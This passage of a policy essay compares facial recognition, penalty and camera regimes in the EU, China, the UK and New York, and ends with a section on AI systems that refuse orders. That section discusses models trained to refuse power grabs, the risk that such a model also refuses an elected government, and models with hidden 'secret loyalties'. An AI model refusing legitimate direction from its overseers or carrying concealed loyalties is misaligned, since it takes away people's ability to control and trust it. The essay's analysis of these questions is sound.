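China and the EU take nearly opposite approaches to linking penalties across areas of life. China's national list of 14 kinds of penalty makes the consequences more predictable, but it still lets authorities punish conduct in one area with restrictions in another. No independent court or legislature can stop the Communist Party from changing the list.

### The Thompson case

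The UK has no statute specifically for police facial recognition. Police rely on their common law powers, within the limits of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. Each force writes its own policy, and the courts decide whether it is good enough. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where.

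On February 23, 2024, live facial recognition near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker who supports young people affected by violence, to a picture of his brother. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the brother was on the watchlist while on bail for allegedly inflicting serious injuries on Thompson. Police stopped Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, which supported his legal challenge, says in *Facial recognition fight* that the police held him for more than 20 minutes although he had shown them identity documents, and later paid him a settlement.

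Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the group's director, asked the High Court to rule the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy unlawful. The force had already tightened the policy in September 2024, dropping watchlist categories for victims, people "at risk of harm" and associates of people on the list. The court dismissed the claim on April 21, 2026. According to its press summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy allows the technology only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The judges thought these rules limited officers' discretion enough for the policy to be lawful.

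The ruling was narrow. The court did not decide whether the policy was disproportionate or broke the police's equality duty, because the claimants did not argue either point. It also refused to consider permanent cameras like Croydon's, calling that speculation.

A clear rule can still permit a lot, as the definition of a crime hotspot shows. As Page describes it, the police divide London into hexagons and score each one using three years of crime data. Those in the top 25 percent of their local command area count as hotspots. Because the measure is relative, every command area has hotspots, however little crime it has, and the map would stay the same if crime halved everywhere. Big Brother Watch says that the policy allows cameras across most of London. The court excluded expert evidence about the cameras' reach because it was deciding whether the rules were clear, not how much they allowed.

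### The bill that Parliament has not yet seen

Thompson plans to appeal, but new legislation may matter more. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on November 4, 2026, the Home Office promised a law specific to facial recognition, separate codes of practice for police and businesses, and independent testing for bias. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Under the proposed law, police could use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. This condition is weak because a force with thousands of names on its watchlist could believe that of almost any busy street. The EU's ban, by contrast, restricts the crimes that justify a search.

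The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain these rules, had not reached Parliament by November 17. William Webster, who oversees police biometrics and public surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan that day in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but said the government had not explained how it would measure necessity, who would judge whether each use was effective and acceptable, or whether the watchdog would have enough money. Meanwhile, the Home Office is paying to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

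Watchlists are already expanding beyond wanted people, and adding another category takes little extra effort once the cameras are running. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used live facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 had apparently done nothing that day to justify an arrest. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports plans to use the technology for civil immigration enforcement, where wrong records could lead officers to stop people who are in the country legally.

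### New York's narrow permission

New York's speed camera law, by contrast, permits one use, catching speeding vehicles in no more than 750 school zones, rather than regulating a general tool. The city can use the images only to decide who is liable, apart from exceptions such as a search warrant, and must destroy them once a case is closed. The $50 fine adds no points to a driver's license, which keeps the penalty from affecting other parts of the driver's life.

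The law also forbids tying the contractor's pay to the number of fines, so the company that first screens the images gains nothing by finding more violations. The city still collects the fines, which gives it some reason to want more of them.

The law also expires unless the state legislature renews it. This is the strongest check in the four systems because supporters have to persuade the legislature again every few years. The legislature let the law lapse in July 2018, and the city had to switch off most of its cameras. Just before schools reopened, Governor Andrew Cuomo used an emergency order to help the city turn them back on. The legislature later renewed the program, most recently until 2030. An expiry date can end a program, but an executive with emergency powers may get around it. The limits also apply only to these cameras, while New York's police run a much larger network of cameras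 and plate readers under other rules.

| | Identifying people | Exposing people | Linking penalties | Control of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Strict limits on live face matching by police | Limited by data protection law | AI social scoring banned | A court or independent body approves live face matching |
| China | Few limits on police | Time limits on many records | Allowed, from a fixed list | No independent check |
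| United Kingdom | Police policy, which courts can review | Limited by data protection law | No specific ban | Police approve their own use; watchdog planned |
| New York speed cameras | Vehicles only | Images not public | No license points or effect on insurance | Legislature must renew the law |

### Who checks the watchlist?

None of these rules would do much to stop a ruler who wants to detain a hundred organizers and can call them a threat to national security. Proposals to limit power more directly start with the watchlist, because if the police can put anyone on it, more accurate cameras only make abuse more efficient.

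Someone independent, such as a judge, could approve each name on a watchlist, but the main objection is the workload. At two minutes per name, a list of 10,000 would take 333 hours. The judge could check a random sample of 100 names instead. If 5 percent of the names on the list did not belong there, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if the police had added ten journalists, the sample would have only about a one in ten chance of including any. Sampling detects careless listing much better than targeted abuse, so the names of journalists, politicians and activists would need separate approval.

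Under a 2016 British law, a judicial commissioner must approve most warrants to intercept communications after a minister has signed them. The Metropolitan Police, however, approves its own facial recognition watchlists, with no comparable independent check.

### A log of the people who were spared

A log of every violation, including those the city let pass, could help a critic of the city prove that a fine was selective enforcement. The system would record each violation before anyone decided what to do about it, then add the decision. Each day the city would publish a digital fingerprint of the log, a short code computed from the records that would no longer match them if someone changed one. The records would stay private, but an outside auditor could inspect them.

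In the earlier example, a city penalizes 500 of 200,000 violators, so random selection would give each violator a 1 in 400 chance of a penalty. If ten reporters at one newspaper had violations on file and the city penalized all ten, an auditor could safely rule out bad luck.

The log can show whom the city spared only if it keeps records of unpunished violations, which an official could use to threaten a journalist. Deleting those records would protect people from blackmail but destroy the evidence of unfairness. A compromise would be to delete names after a few months and let only the auditor search by name before then, though this works only if the auditor is honest and independent.

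No police force appears to publish such a log. Web browsers use public, tamper-evident logs to help catch fraudulent website certificates, so the technology exists. The UK plans a public register of AI used by police, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*, but it would list the tools and how police tested them, not the people affected.

### Putting officials under the same cameras

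Officials who face the same cameras and fines as everyone else have a reason to keep the rules mild, but they also control the exceptions. Some exceptions are sensible, such as those for ambulances or undercover officers, yet exceptions tend to grow. In 2008 the Orange County Register reported that a California program to hide the home addresses of police and other officials also helped many of them escape tolls and red-light camera fines.

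Equal treatment has partial precedents. Chinese courts have put some local governments on their blacklist for failing to pay debts, and New York's cameras can ticket city vehicles. But equal treatment restrains a ruler only when he might break the rules himself. It doesn't restrain a leader who uses surveillance to find people planning protests, because he isn't planning one.

### Machines that refuse

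AI systems could also refuse orders, as human enforcers can. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes training them to refuse to help anyone seize power, whoever gives the order. Anthropic has tried a version of this. In the document it uses to shape Claude's character, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. The document covers the company's general models, but not necessarily those it builds for specialized uses.

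To refuse an order, an AI system has to recognize what its work is being used for. Face-matching software receives two pictures, which don't show whether the person is a murderer or a union organizer. A language model that reads orders and reports has more information, but a ruler could split the work into pieces that look harmless. Lawful orders are harder to handle than unlawful ones. Iran's headscarf rule is law, so a system trained only to obey the law would help enforce it.

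The deeper objection is that a machine that can refuse a tyrant can also refuse an elected government. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic, but Anthropic's refusal was written into a contract that officials could read. A refusal trained into a model is harder to inspect, and it can look to outsiders like the secret loyalties that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about. Companies could publish their refusal rules and let outsiders test whether the model follows them and has no hidden ones. That would reassure a democratic government, but a ruler who wanted an obedient system could still buy or build one without those rules.
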